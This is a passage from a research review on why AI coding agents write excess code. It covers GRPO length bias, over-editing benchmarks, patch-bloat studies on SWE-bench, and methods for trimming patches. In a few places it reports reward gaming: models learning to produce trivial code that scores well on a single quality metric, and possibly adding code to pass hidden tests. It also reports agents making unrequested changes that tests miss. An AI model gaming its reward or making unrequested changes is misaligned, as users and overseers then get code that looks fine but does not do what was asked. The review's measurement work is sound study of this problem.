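A positive $A_i$ makes the tokens in that answer more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. GRPO also divides $A_i$ by the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose two of four answers are correct, so the correct ones get +1 and the wrong ones get −1. Each token in a wrong answer of 200 tokens then gets −0.005, while each token in a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens gets only −0.0005. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones. For correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

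In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias and removed it, along with the division by the standard deviation. They then trained a small model on mathematics problems with each version of the algorithm. With the original, answers kept getting longer even as improvement slowed. The corrected version largely prevented this, and wrong answers in particular became much shorter. They also found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose definition doesn't call for it.

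Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *λ-GRPO* (2025) reports that training methods of this kind almost always produce needlessly long answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias is not very significant in GRPO, because the effects of right and wrong answers roughly balance, but is more pronounced in a related algorithm, GSPO. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes a training method that shortens answers and often improves results, so at least some of the length was unnecessary.

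GRPO's bias would be a poor explanation for most complaints about coding agents anyway, because it lengthens wrong answers and shortens correct ones. The excess that developers describe is mostly in software that works, as in the website owner's case, where the totals were right.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies, published between July 2021 and October 2026, of ways to improve AI-written code. Kadam considers both length biases plausible contributors to wordy code but notes that neither group of researchers studied code quality. He also knows of no direct measurement of whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code. One need not lead to the other, since a model can reason for thousands of tokens and then change one line.

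### Rewards for passing tests, and practice on large projects

Training can also reward an agent for passing tests. If the reward depends only on the tests, the 20-line script and the web application earn the same reward for producing the right weekly totals. Such a reward neither penalises nor favours larger programs.

Training that rewards only passing hidden tests would favour extra code if extra code made passing more likely. Suppose that a short patch passes 80% of the time, and that a version twice as long, with checks for unusual input, passes 82% of the time. Such training will push the model towards the longer patch. If a pass earns a reward of 1, subtracting just 0.03 for the additional length would give the short patch the higher average reward. Many of the removable pieces that Goel and colleagues found in agents' patches raised or hid errors on inputs close to the tested ones,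 which is roughly what one would expect from a model that had learned to add code in case a hidden test required it.

However, extra code can also introduce faults, in which case the shorter patch would be more likely to pass the tests. To measure which effect is stronger, researchers would have to train the same model with and without a penalty for length and compare the code. None of the work on length bias described above did this for coding agents, although other researchers have trained models to make smaller edits to faulty code.

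Models could game a penalty for length by writing programs that do too little. Kadam found that optimising for a single automatic measure of quality invites gaming, and in some cases models learned to produce trivial code that scored well. Only 70 of the 628 studies measured any aspect of quality other than the one they were trying to improve. A researcher who rewards short code and measures only its length could easily miss the problem.

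Another conjecture is that agents learn to build large foundations because they practise on large projects. An AI company that wants agents to create whole applications on their own will presumably train them on such tasks. Splitting a program into layers and leaving room for later features may help on large projects, and the agent may then do the same for a program with one feature. The training might also make agents overambitious. If developers keep raising the difficulty until the agent succeeds only half the time, and then train it on the successes, it will learn to attempt designs it can't yet build reliably.

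This would explain the web application better than a bias towards long answers does, because the problem there is the choice of design. But it is a guess based on a couple of users' experiences. It also doesn't fit well with the behaviour of the academic's agents, which kept making the smallest patch that would pass the tests, unless agents behave differently when they start a program and when they change one. One could test the conjecture by training copies of a model on small projects, large projects or both, and asking each copy to write the log script.

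### Who pays for tokens

Wespiser also mentions a commercial reason for expansion: "Tokens are monetized." Companies that charge for model use by the token earn more when agents use more tokens, so they might have little reason to make agents concise.

The extra lines earn the seller almost nothing when they are written. Pike gives a price of $10 per million tokens for Claude Fable, one of the most expensive models in mid-2026. If a line of code takes about ten tokens, writing 200 lines costs two cents. Nearly all of the $10 in the example would therefore pay for the agent's reading, testing and failed attempts. A seller benefits from a bloated program mainly later, when agents have to read it to make the next change. Where customers pay a fixed subscription, the incentive reverses, because each extra token within the allowance costs the seller money.

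Anthropic has told its customers how to get less code. Its *Anti-Overengineering Prompt*, reproduced in a prompt library, instructs its Opus 4.5 model to make only changes that the user requested or that are clearly necessary, and adds that "a bug fix doesn't need surrounding code cleaned up". A company trying to sell as many tokens as possible would be unlikely to publish that. But the prompt does suggest that Anthropic knew about the problem, and instructions may not be enough to solve it. When Kadam gave four models general instructions to write good code, automatic checkers found more problems in the results, and the code's complexity barely changed. However, he didn't specifically ask for less code.

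Token bills can also restrain the customer. Pike and his co-founder cut their spending sharply within a couple of days and kept most of their speed, so a good part of the $10,000 a week had bought them little. Some of the waste came from agents running on a provider's computers, which submitted unfinished work about ten times as often as agents the founders supervised directly. Each submission set off another round of automatic tests and AI checks. Pike advises letting agents sit idle while people work out what they need to build. A token bill is a cruder restraint than this, because it rises with all of an agent's activity, including careful testing and the removal of old code, and a needless feature may add little to it.

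People who work at AI companies may not get even this signal. Pike quotes OpenAI engineers who wrote that a failed attempt by an agent costs them almost nothing, and points out that this is true only if the tokens are free. So the people who design coding agents may have less reason than their customers to notice waste.

### Who gets credit for using them

Some employers have treated heavy use of agents as an achievement. Pike recalls that StrongDM, a software company, said in February 2026 that firms should be spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day. At Meta, low token use can count against an engineer in performance reviews. Orosz reports that very high use there counts in favour of engineers who are already doing outstanding work. Managers take it as a sign that those engineers are investing in AI and improving how they work.

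According to Uber, its engineers who use agents on at least 20 days a month open 52% more pull requests than those who use AI less. The company's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, has described AI as transforming these engineers' productivity, but Orosz objects that the comparison leaves out the quality of the pull requests and whether they helped the business. It also doesn't show that agents caused the difference, because engineers who already opened many pull requests may have adopted agents more eagerly. In 1995, Wirth warned against judging programmers by the number of lines they "ejected" per day.

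These policies may not last. Orosz wrote in March 2026, and by the end of June, according to Pike, Uber was publicly criticising AI companies over the cost of agents. Engineers could also meet a token target without writing unnecessary code, by having agents test or delete code instead. But an engineer who has the agent build the $500 feature gets credit for a pull request and for using AI, while the company pays the $810.

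## Experiments on short programs and one-line repairs

Developers who complain that an agent wrote too much are comparing its code with their own idea of what the task needed. Researchers can get a firmer standard by introducing a bug into a working program. Reversing that change repairs the program, so they know in advance how small a correct fix can be.

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, did this with 400 short Python functions from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with solutions and tests. They planted one or two small faults in each solution, for example changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" or making a loop run once too often, and kept the broken function only if it failed the tests. The functions average about ten lines, and the longest has 34. Each minimal fix changes at most two lines, and half change a single token (a unit of code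 such as a name, a number or a bracket).

Each model received the problem description and the broken function, and replied with a repaired version. It had no other files to read and couldn't run the tests, so it wasn't working as a coding agent. The experiment shows how the models respond on their own to a simple repair request.

### Counting the extra edits

Suppose the log script calculates average weekly visits with the line `return sum(visits) / weeks`, and a researcher replaces the division sign with a multiplication sign. The line has seven tokens: `return`, `sum`, `(`, `visits`, `)`, the operator and `weeks`. The minimal fix changes only the operator, so its edit distance is 1/7, or about 0.14.

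A model might instead write `return sum(visits) / weeks if weeks else 0`, which also returns zero when there are no weeks to divide by. That version replaces the same token and adds four more, which makes five edits. It has 11 tokens, so its distance from the broken line is 5/11, or about 0.45. The excess edit distance is the difference between the two:

$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C) = \frac{5}{11} - \frac{1}{7} \approx 0.31$$

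Here $C$ is the broken code, $G$ the minimal fix and $M$ the model's version. The distance $d$ is the smallest number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. In a function of 110 tokens, the benchmark's average, the same four extra tokens would give an excess of only 0.035. Zhu and colleagues ignored comments and formatting. They also scored only repairs that passed the tests, because a model that returned the broken code unchanged would otherwise appear restrained.

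They tested 50 configurations, counting a model with and without extended reasoning as two. When the prompt simply asked for a fix, the mean excess was 0.195. In a function of average length, that means changing roughly 20 to 30 tokens when one or two would do. The extra edits weren't associated with better repairs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, without extended reasoning, passed 92% of the tasks with a mean excess of 0.07, while OpenAI's GPT-5, with high reasoning, passed 71% with a mean excess of 0.44.

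Zhu and colleagues gave 20 models a function in which a boundary was off by one. Changing a single line is enough to pass all five tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also passed them, but it deleted five lines and added 60, with code to check the input, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. Each model attempted the repair five times. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60, so the function can't have needed a rewrite. The newest models weren't consistently more restrained than the ones they replaced.

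The same researchers also measured how often models make unnecessary changes, which developers' complaints don't show. They broke the 400 functions in more ways to make 2,000 tasks, and five leading models produced 8,195 repairs that passed. Only about a third of these had no excess, so the models usually changed more than they needed to. But they rarely rewrote most of a function, since only 6% of the repairs had an excess of 0.5 or more. GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of those 530 repairs, although it made only a fifth of the attempts.

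Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort the 530 large repairs into overlapping groups. Of these repairs, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, 63% solved the problem again instead of repairing the existing code, and 24% added features, such as extra labels on a chart. More worryingly, 35% changed what the function returned or what it did to other data. One function was supposed to write measurements of processor use to a file, one record per line. GPT-5.5 repaired it but also made it write a single combined array. The tests still passed, although the change would break any program that read the file line by line. Goel and colleagues had found similar untested changes in agents' patches.

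Mean excess was highest, at 0.35, for faults in slices, which are expressions that take part of a list, such as its second to fifth items. Models had little trouble finding these faults, since they repaired a wrong slice boundary 87% of the time. Faults in list positions and sort order came next, with a mean excess of 0.24. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a one-token fault of this kind can look like evidence of a deeper problem, such as unsafe handling of lists, so the model adds protection against that too. The figure for slices may rest on few functions, since only three of the original 400 tasks contained such a fault.

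To check the measure, three developers with five to ten years' experience compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which model had written them. The repair that most of them preferred had the lower excess 95% of the time when they judged ease of review, and 97% when they judged faithfulness to the original. A separate inspection of 100 repairs with high excess found that 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were legitimate alternative fixes and four were unclear, so the measure somewhat overstates over-editing.

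Calling an edit unnecessary also assumes that the original function was good enough. If the function crashed on missing data, a model that fixed this would get a worse score, even if users would welcome the change. No human programmers attempted the repairs, so we don't know how much other code they would have tidied up.

Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where a small change is right, so their results are good evidence that many models change too much by default. The results don't show whether a model would build too much when someone asks for a new feature or, like the website owner, for a whole program.

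### Asking for smaller edits

The original request was "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The word "complete" may have encouraged additions. In a second version, Zhu and colleagues added "but keep as much of the original code as possible".

The mean excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell in all 50 configurations. With high reasoning, GPT-5.5's excess fell by nearly half, from 0.30 to 0.16, whereas Opus 4.7 had little excess to remove. Other wordings also reduced the excess. A limit of three changed lines cut the excess of Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model, from 0.12 to 0.02 and left its pass rate about the same.

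Kadam's general instructions to write good code may have achieved less because they didn't tell the model which code to leave unchanged. But an instruction to keep the original code only helps if there is already code to keep, and the website owner had none when she asked for her weekly totals.

The added words also raised the average pass rate by 2.3 percentage points, to 83.7%. That counts against the idea that models add code because it helps them pass hidden tests, since asking for less code should then have lowered the pass rate. The evidence isn't strong, because each function was already correct apart from the planted faults, so further changes could break it but could hardly help it pass.

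Extended reasoning had no consistent effect on the excess. With the plain request, it slightly reduced the excess in most of the models Zhu and colleagues compared, but GPT-5.5 added considerably more branching and nesting when it reasoned. Larger models didn't reliably produce less excess either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, larger models generally passed more tests, but the mean excess rose from 0.108 in the 14-billion-parameter version to 0.127 in the 32-billion-parameter version.

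*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), a similar test built by a separate group at about the same time, measures precision, roughly the share of changed lines that the repair needed. Every model in its main experiment was told to make minimal edits. On 5,751 programs with planted one-line faults, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests 76% of the time, but its precision was 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed equally often with a precision of 72%. The researchers had first removed tasks that most of the models solved perfectly, so these figures make the models look worse than they would on a more ordinary mix of faults.

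The group also tested Claude Code, which could run the tests and try again, and its precision was about 50%. Letting models revise their answers generally helped them pass but didn't make their edits more precise, as one would expect if a model revises only when tests fail. Newer models did better on a second set with longer faults, some of them in files from real repositories, but they still differed a lot. Opus 4.7 passed 76% of the time with a precision of 78%, and GPT-5.5 passed 84% of the time with a precision of 61%.

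### Training models to edit less

Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to repair broken functions with smaller edits, and compared several training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce minimal fixes that the researchers supply. In preference training, it learns to favour the smaller of two working repairs. For reinforcement learning, they used a form of GRPO in which the model made 16 attempts at each program.

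During reinforcement learning, a failed repair earned a reward of −0.2, and a working one earned 0.1 minus its excess edit distance. The model's version of the line from the log script had an excess of 0.31, so it would earn −0.21, slightly less than a failed repair.

After training, the researchers tested the model on the kinds of fault it had practised on and on 20 new kinds. They also used LiveCodeBench, a set of general programming problems, to check whether the training had damaged other skills. The model had scored 32.6% on LiveCodeBench before training.

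| Training method | Pass rate, familiar faults | Pass rate, new faults | Mean excess, new faults | General problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

With supervised fine-tuning, the model repaired nearly all the familiar faults but fewer than half of the new ones, and it lost much of its general ability. (Its excess is slightly negative because some of its repairs changed less than undoing the planted fault would have.) With reinforcement learning, the model still made small edits when the faults were new. It also made smaller edits to real faults in Java programs, where the mean excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, but it repaired only about 7% of those faults with or without the training.

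Zhu and colleagues also trained the same model with and without a penalty for size, a comparison that was missing from the research on length bias. When rewarded only for passing the tests, the model repaired 73.5% of the new faults with a mean excess of 0.189. With the penalty added, it repaired 78.2% with a mean excess of 0.050. So the penalty made the edits much smaller without reducing accuracy. Such a penalty is easy to set when researchers have planted the fault and know the size of the fix, but it would be much harder to set for a request to build something new.

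*QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reduced over-editing by rewarding small edits. But supervised fine-tuning may be more useful than the table suggests. *PAFT* (2026) describes a version designed to preserve working code. On Java repairs, this version fixed more faults than standard fine-tuning and, in most settings, made smaller edits.

### Programs written from scratch

Researchers usually compare a new program with what people wrote for the same task, because there is no minimal fix to measure it against. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026) had 20 student programmers write short Python programs with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The programs averaged 75 lines with Copilot and 46 without it. Their complexity, a measure based on branching and the number of independent paths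 through the code, was 15 with Copilot and 7 without it.

Much of the extra code may have been necessary. With Copilot, 32 of 40 solutions were correct and 35 ran without errors, compared with 18 and 19 without it. Some of the unassisted solutions were unfinished or only outlines, which are shorter than complete programs. The students working without Copilot also couldn't look anything up, though they would have in ordinary work.

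Comparing only correct solutions is fairer, and *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (2026) does this for a set of programming challenges. Human solutions generally had lower cyclomatic complexity (fewer independent paths through the code) than those from OpenAI models between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, but the human functions were longer. On harder tasks, the GPT-5 models wrote more complex code than the GPT-4 models.

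Comparisons from 2025 often favoured code written by models over code written by people, though those models are now well out of date. *code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 200 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Every model in the study wrote more complex Python than people had, but all except one wrote simpler C and C++. The models' code also tended to score as easier to maintain.

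That score comes from a formula that combines length, branching and the variety of symbols in the code, so length alone tends to worsen a program's score. Saghi and colleagues found that the programs written with Copilot scored lower on maintainability, but this therefore adds little to the line counts. Xu and colleagues give a version of the formula that also awards points for comments, which isn't always sensible. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) reports that redundant comments were the second most frequent problem in hard-to-read machine-written code, after excessive complexity.

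Another comparison shows that an automatic checker can rate code well even when it doesn't work. In *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025) found that the checker flagged fewer bugs in GPT-4o's Python solutions than in human ones and generally estimated that GPT-4o's would take less time to fix. When the researchers ran a small sample, all 15 human solutions passed, but only 53% of those that GPT-4o had written without seeing examples did. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) warns against treating short or simple machine-generated code as good code, because it may just be incomplete.

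Newer studies haven't settled the question, partly because many of them still use small or old models. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) compared human and machine solutions to 1,651 problems in five languages, using models such as GPT-4.1-mini. The models' programs were generally shorter and simpler than the human ones, except in Python. Xu and colleagues had found the same exception. Both studies took their human code from collections of solutions to programming problems, and people who enter programming contests often write very terse Python, which may explain some of the difference.

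Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) ran the largest comparison, in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*. They had several models write their own version of each of 787,562 functions from open-source projects, given only the function's description, name and inputs. The models' versions had about half as many lines and half the cyclomatic complexity. But the models couldn't know about special cases that the maintainers had learned to handle over the years. Improta and colleagues worry that such compressed code omits error handling and edge cases. If so, much of the omitted code was needed.

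Models left out useful checks when writing functions but added needless ones when repairing them, and the age of the models is a likely reason for the difference. For Python and Java, Improta and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo and two older open models, whereas Zhu and colleagues tested mostly recent ones. When Improta and colleagues gave 2,000 of the same descriptions to gpt-oss-20B, a newer OpenAI model, it wrote longer functions than GPT-3.5-turbo had. Current models may well write functions as long as human-written ones, or longer, but this comparison can't show that.

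The way developers combine models can also add code. *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares ways of dividing short Python problems among several AI agents. Setups with more planning and criticism produced code that was 50% to 130% more complex, without solving more problems. Adding an agent that ran the code to find faults didn't have this effect.

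## Experiments on changes to whole repositories

A repository is the complete set of files that make up a software project. To fix a fault in one, an agent first has to find the right place among possibly thousands of files. Researchers did not plant these faults and don't know the minimal fix, so they usually compare the agent's patch with the one the project's developer wrote for the same issue. Most take their issues from SWE-bench Verified and examine only patches that passed its tests.

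### Patch length

Wang and colleagues measure length with a bloat ratio. They remove new files, changes to tests and anything that isn't Python from both patches, then divide the number of characters left in the agent's patch by the number left in the developer's. If the agent's patch has 720 characters left and the developer's has 400, the ratio is 1.8. They call a patch bloated if its ratio is above 1.5.

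The models compared, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all ran in the same simple agent program. Their average ratios were between 1 and roughly 2. More than 15% of every model's successful patches were bloated, so the averages weren't due only to a few huge patches. Newer models tended to have higher average ratios and a larger share of bloated patches. Models that solved more tasks didn't consistently write longer or shorter patches than the others.

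Two AI models then reviewed every patch that was longer than the developer's to identify why. They attributed the extra length to wordy code in around 60% of these patches, changes beyond the task in 50% to 65%, and overly defensive code in 20% to 30%. But they had to assume that the developer's patch was minimal and optimal, and to pick at least one fault from a list of five, so neither could answer that the agent had needed the extra code. The percentages are a rough guide to which faults are most common, but they don't show how much of the extra length was unnecessary.

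The ratio also excludes some of the worst excess because it doesn't count new files. This leaves out the scripts that agents write to reproduce a fault, but also any needless module the agent added. The website owner's unwanted application would consist almost entirely of new files, so it would barely affect the ratio.

A patch can be too long and still incomplete. The same two AI models also compared what the patches did, and agreed that 57% of the successful ones behaved differently from the developer's. About a fifth omitted something that the developer's patch did, and more than a tenth contained unrelated changes.

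In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) counted changed lines instead of characters. They collected successful patches from 28 systems on the benchmark's leaderboard in November 2025, and all 28 changed more lines than the developers had. The median system changed 122% more lines and 13% more files, with 44% higher cyclomatic complexity. Agentless, which follows a fixed series of steps instead of letting the model decide what to do next, had the smallest excess, at 18% more lines.

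These totals include tests and the scripts that agents write to reproduce faults. Only the four systems that edited such files most often changed more than ten times as many lines as the developers. One of them, from the Chinese company Zai, changed about 150 times as many. But tests and scripts can't explain all of the difference, because two of the most successful systems, Trae and Lingxi, edited none in their successful patches and still changed 98% and 82% more lines than the developers.

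The averaging method explains some of it. Suppose a developer changes 2 lines to fix one fault and 98 to fix another, and an agent changes 8 and 92. Both change 100 lines in total, but the agent changes 4 times as many lines as the developer for the first fault and 0.94 times as many for the second. The average of those ratios is 2.47, or 147% more. Luo and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both average ratios in this way, which gives a lot of weight to tiny fixes. Changing eight lines where two would do is still over-editing, but in this example the reviewer has no more changed lines to read overall.

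Luo and colleagues also looked for features of the systems that went with longer patches. Systems explicitly instructed to keep changes small produced patches about as long as those from systems without that instruction (209% and 191% longer than the developers', respectively). This doesn't necessarily contradict Zhu and colleagues, who found that asking for smaller edits reduced the excess in every configuration they tried. Zhu and colleagues gave the same models two different prompts, whereas Luo and colleagues compared different systems. Some of those systems' designers may have added the instruction because the patches were too long without it.

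Systems that repeatedly revised a patch changed, on average, 406% more lines than the developers did, compared with 96% more for systems that didn't. The averages exaggerate the difference between the two groups, which was 0.21 on a scale from 0 (neither group tends to have longer patches) to 1 (every patch in one group is longer than every patch in the other).

### Shorter patches that scored worse

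*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a Python project, which agents must change to pass the tests of a later version. The two versions are on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. One agent reads the failing tests and writes a short list of requirements, another changes the code, and they repeat this up to 20 times.

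On the tasks they completed, all 20 models changed fewer lines than the human developers had. Most also did better than the developers on surface style, such as line length and variable names. But all 20 did worse on the maintainability index, which combines length, branching and the variety of symbols. Chen and colleagues conclude that the developers' extra lines weren't redundant, because they improved the code's structure.

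The short patches don't show that agents write concisely when left to themselves, because these agents had good reasons to write less. They were instructed to make only necessary changes, not to "over-develop", and not to edit the tests. They could also stop once the tests passed, while the developers had spent eight months on whatever their projects needed, probably including work that none of those tests checked.

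The low maintainability scores are harder to dismiss. An agent told to change as little as possible is unlikely, for example, to split one long file into several short ones, because that changes many lines, even though it can improve the score. The academic whose agents kept choosing the smallest patch had the same complaint. Limiting the size of each patch could therefore leave a project with worse code, even if every patch looks restrained.

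### Undoing one change at a time

Length alone can't show whether the extra lines were needed, so Goel and colleagues tested this by undoing parts of each patch. This also showed how much of the developers' own code the benchmark's tests don't check.

Suppose an agent changes the log script so that weeks start on Monday, and its patch has five separate blocks of code. The first changes the first day of the week, the second handles a week that spans two years, the third passes the new setting to the report, the fourth corrects the report's heading, and the fifth silently skips any entry with a malformed date. All the tests pass. They still pass if the researchers undo only the fifth block, but undoing any of the other four makes a test fail.

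$$\text{share needed} = \frac{\text{blocks whose removal makes a test fail}}{\text{all code blocks}} = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8$$

A new file counts as a single block, however long it is. Tests the agent wrote don't count in this calculation, because the benchmark replaces them with its own before grading, so removing them would almost never change the result.

Goel and colleagues applied the method to 7,660 successful patches that 18 models had written with GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Of these, 6,728 were for SWE-bench Verified and 932 for DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks.

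On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, close to what Luo and colleagues had found. The ratio was 1.09 without test files and 0.86 for code alone, so most of the models changed fewer lines of code than the developers did.

The figure of 2.33 isn't a fair comparison, because it counts the agent's tests but not the developer's, which the benchmark stores separately from the patch. Suppose a developer and an agent each change 10 lines of code, and the developer adds 15 lines of tests while the agent adds 13. The agent has written 23 lines in total and the developer 25, but the calculation divides 23 by 10 and gives a ratio of 2.3.

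The 18 models are also newer than the ones Wang and colleagues compared. If patches had kept growing with each new model, the ratio for code alone should be well above 1 by now. The growth may have stopped, but the two measures also differ, because the bloat ratio includes comments and gives more weight to tiny fixes.

Of the edits that went beyond the needed code, 61% were to tests, 21% to code, 13% to documentation and 5% to comments or formatting. This breakdown counts every test edit as extra, although many reviewers would have wanted the tests, and the tests caught most of the bugs the researchers planted.

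On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed, compared with 86.4% in a developer's. Eleven models left less unneeded code than the developers, and four showed no clear difference. The other three, all versions of Google's Gemini Flash, left more. Gemini 3.7 Flash left 1.23 unneeded blocks per task and Claude Sonnet 5 left 0.34, although each solved about 81% of the tasks. A model can evidently leave less unneeded code without solving fewer tasks.

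These averages understate how much unneeded code both agents and developers write. The average needed share can be 86.4% even though the same tests found 33% of developers' blocks unneeded, because the average gives every patch equal weight and about half of the developers' patches have only one block of code. Removing that block would undo the whole fix, so those patches automatically score 100%. Among patches with at least two blocks, the share needed to pass the tests was about 75% for agents and 73% for developers.

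### Longer tasks

The SWE-bench Verified tasks are mostly small repairs. DeepSWE has 113 tasks in five programming languages, and most of them require a new feature. Its patches have about six times as many blocks as those in SWE-bench Verified.

On these longer tasks, code made up 58% of the extra edits and tests only 26%. Both groups produced more unneeded code, as the needed share fell to 79.7% for agents and 78.5% for developers. The agents still did about as well as the developers.

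The models that solved more DeepSWE tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code. The correlation between a model's success rate and its needed share was −0.59, or −0.52 after the researchers adjusted for which tasks each model had solved. On SWE-bench Verified there was almost no relationship. The comparison included only 17 models, so a few could change the correlation considerably. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one exception to the pattern. It solved 66% of the tasks but left less unneeded code than most of the others.

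If the pattern holds, better models won't eliminate the problem on longer tasks. The pattern would also fit the conjecture that training rewards extra code when it makes success more likely. But these figures can't show whether the unneeded blocks helped the models succeed or whether successful models just happened to write them.

### Stricter and looser standards of need

For their stronger check, Goel and colleagues took 3,559 of the blocks that the tests hadn't needed in the agents' SWE-bench Verified patches. They had an AI model write short programs that called the code in each block, then ran these programs on the agent's patch, on the same patch without the block, and on the developer's version.

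About 35% of the blocks did something that the developer's patch also did but no test checked. Another 45% did something that the developer's patch did not. About 11% made no difference, and the results for the remaining 8% were mixed or matched neither version. A reviewer therefore can't safely skip the extra code by assuming it does nothing.

The comparison between agents and developers depends on which of these blocks count as needed.

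| A block counts as needed if | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| a test fails without it | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| a test fails without it, or it does something the developer's patch also does | 92.5% | 97.0% |
| a test fails without it, or it changes behaviour in any way | 97.8% | 97.0% |

Agents are slightly ahead if only tests count, but 4.5 percentage points behind under the standard in the middle row. Among patches with at least two blocks of code, they are 11 points behind. The middle row's standard comes closest to what a user would mean by unrequested behaviour, because a block can count as unrequested even if it does something.

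However, it partly compares developers' code with itself, so even a pointless feature in a developer's patch would count as needed. The developers therefore have the same score in the last two rows. The standard in the last row is the same for developers and agents, but only because it accepts every unrequested feature, so even a needless login page would count as needed code.

A fair comparison would require people to judge both kinds of patch without knowing who wrote them. The researchers prepared 80 blocks for this purpose but left the labelling to future work. Until then, their count of unrequested changes is more informative than the comparison. They found 1,586 blocks that did something the developer's patch didn't, or about one for every four patches, so most patches probably had none.

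Goel and colleagues also traced each of the 3,987 unneeded blocks of code to the point in the agent's work where it was last changed. The agents wrote 83% of the blocks as part of the fix and another 11% while revising it. Only 154 came from debugging, though the researchers had expected to find many leftovers from that stage, such as print statements and abandoned experiments. A tool that tidied up after debugging would therefore have removed very little.

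All three researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, so they have an interest in showing that Copilot's agent doesn't write too much. But they also published the standard that makes the agent look worse. When they ran some of the same models in Claude Code and in OpenAI's Codex, the needed share changed by less than two percentage points.

GPT-6.1 Sol, which wrote the behaviour checks, was also one of the 18 models under test. The researchers repeated the checks on a sample of 388 blocks using Claude Opus 5.5, which detected a change in behaviour in 81% of them, compared with 89% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The exact percentage is uncertain, but most of the unneeded code changes the program's behaviour.

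SWE-bench Verified may also make agents look more restrained than they are. Its issues and their solutions are public, so a model trained on a developer's patch could reproduce it, matching its length. The same model might still write too much in a company's private code.

### Trimming patches afterwards

If agents write most of the excess as part of the fix, one option is to remove it after they finish. Someone with a new issue doesn't have the benchmark's tests to guide the removal, so Goel and colleagues tried methods that use only what the agent and the repository already provide.

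The simplest approach was to stop the agent as soon as its own tests passed. In patches where the agent had kept editing after that point, this removed only 2% of the code blocks, because the agent had already written most of the unneeded code.

They also gave each finished patch to the model that wrote it, or to a closely related model, and asked it to justify every change and drop those it couldn't. In a third method, automatic pruning, a program removed a block whenever the agent's tests and the repository's existing tests still passed without it. The table uses the standard that counts a block as needed if the developer's patch does the same thing.

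| Method | Removed blocks that were unneeded | Unneeded blocks it removed | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model audits the patch | 66% | 36% | 98% |
| Automatic pruning | 46% | 67% | 89% |
| Remove only what both would remove | 68% | 27% | 98% |

Pruning removed about two thirds of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and about one patch in nine stopped working. If the agent's tests for the log script checked the weekly totals but not the new heading, pruning would delete the heading along with the rule about malformed dates. The researchers could prune only 2,495 of the 6,724 patches, because most of the others had no separate test command to rerun.

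The audit was much safer but left nearly two thirds of the unneeded code in place. Models were somewhat selective in what they removed. Among the blocks that no test needed, they removed 40% of those that made the program behave differently from the developer's version, but only 15% of those that did not. The audit is probably the better choice for someone who would have to repair a broken patch by hand, since it removes some of the excess and rarely breaks the patch.

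Luo and colleagues built a tool called RECAP that rewrites a patch instead of only deleting blocks. In one case, it replaced four nearly identical checks with a single loop. The tool uses a fairly small model with 27 billion parameters. To make most of the model's training examples, the researchers had GPT-5.2 pad developers' concise patches with unnecessary helper functions, special cases and comments. The small model then learned to turn the padded patches back into the originals.

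The researchers tried RECAP on patches from four systems. On average, these patches changed 242% more lines than the developers' patches, and RECAP reduced the excess to 4%. The number of solved tasks rose slightly for two systems, rose by 24 for a third, and fell by four for the last. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to shorten the same patches, each system solved 29 to 44 fewer tasks.

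RECAP broke 93 of the 1,300 patches that had worked, or about 7%. The total number of working patches still rose because it repaired 121 that had failed. This net gain improves a benchmark score, but it is less attractive to someone who already has a working patch and only wants it shorter. Goel and colleagues started only from working patches, so their methods could not offset broken patches by repairing failed ones.

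RECAP can also keep the original patch whenever the shorter one fails the tests. With this fallback, it lost no solved tasks, and each of the four systems solved between 23 and 42 more. But the fallback relied on the benchmark's own tests, which are unavailable for a new issue.

The shortened patches may also have lost useful code that the tests didn't cover. Their net size (lines added minus lines deleted) was 40% below that of the developers' patches. RECAP may simply have found neater solutions, but tests that miss so much of the developers' own code could easily fail to detect the loss of something useful.

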